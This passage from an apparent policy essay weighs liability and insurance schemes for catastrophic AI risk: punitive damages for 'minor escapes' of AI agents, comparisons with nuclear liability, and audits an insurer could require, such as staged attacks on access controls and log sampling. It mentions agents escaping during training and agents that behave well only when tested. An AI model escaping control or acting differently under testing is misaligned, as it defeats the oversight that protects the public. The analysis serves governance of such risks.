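Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for risks too large to insure by adding punitive damages when an agent causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Suppose a careless practice leads to one catastrophe, valued at $1 trillion, for every 1,000 minor escapes. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each minor escape would make developers pay the full expected cost of the catastrophe before it happened. This directly addresses the problem of a company that couldn't pay afterwards. But it depends on minor escapes coming first, and courts would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that insurers can't estimate.

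Allen points out that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model. This is a strong objection to copying the scheme for every company that uses agents, but it matters less for an agent that escapes during training or internal use, because only a few developers train the most capable models.

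The more basic objection is that no payment can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them, or that leaves no courts or insurers to settle the claim. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the nuclear cap limits liability but not the harm. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a developer if nobody would be left to sue. Premiums and Weil's damages avoid part of this problem because the developer pays in advance. But they would still let a rich company buy permission to take a risk that the public might refuse at any price. Trout accepts that insurance can't replace regulation and leaves strictly uninsurable losses to the government.

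### What an insurer can enforce

Insurers can best enforce the parts of a safety case that an inspector can check and a client can fix. For the coding agent, an insurer could require 180 staged attacks on the access controls from different staff accounts. It could sample the logs itself and measure how quickly staff respond at night. It could also require the developer to report new tools and incidents promptly, and end the cover if the developer did not. Many developers do some of this voluntarily, but a policy would make it a condition of being paid after an accident.

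To judge the claim that the agent is unlikely to attempt an escape, an insurer must rely on the researchers who test models and examine their internal activity, because it has no special way to tell a sound agent from one that behaves well only when tested. The insurer also needs legislators to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable.

Refusing cover stops a company only if it needs the cover to operate. A business customer may insist on seeing a certificate before it buys an agent, but no customer is involved when a developer trains a model or gives it to its own staff. Insurers would have power over those steps only if the law required developers to get cover first.
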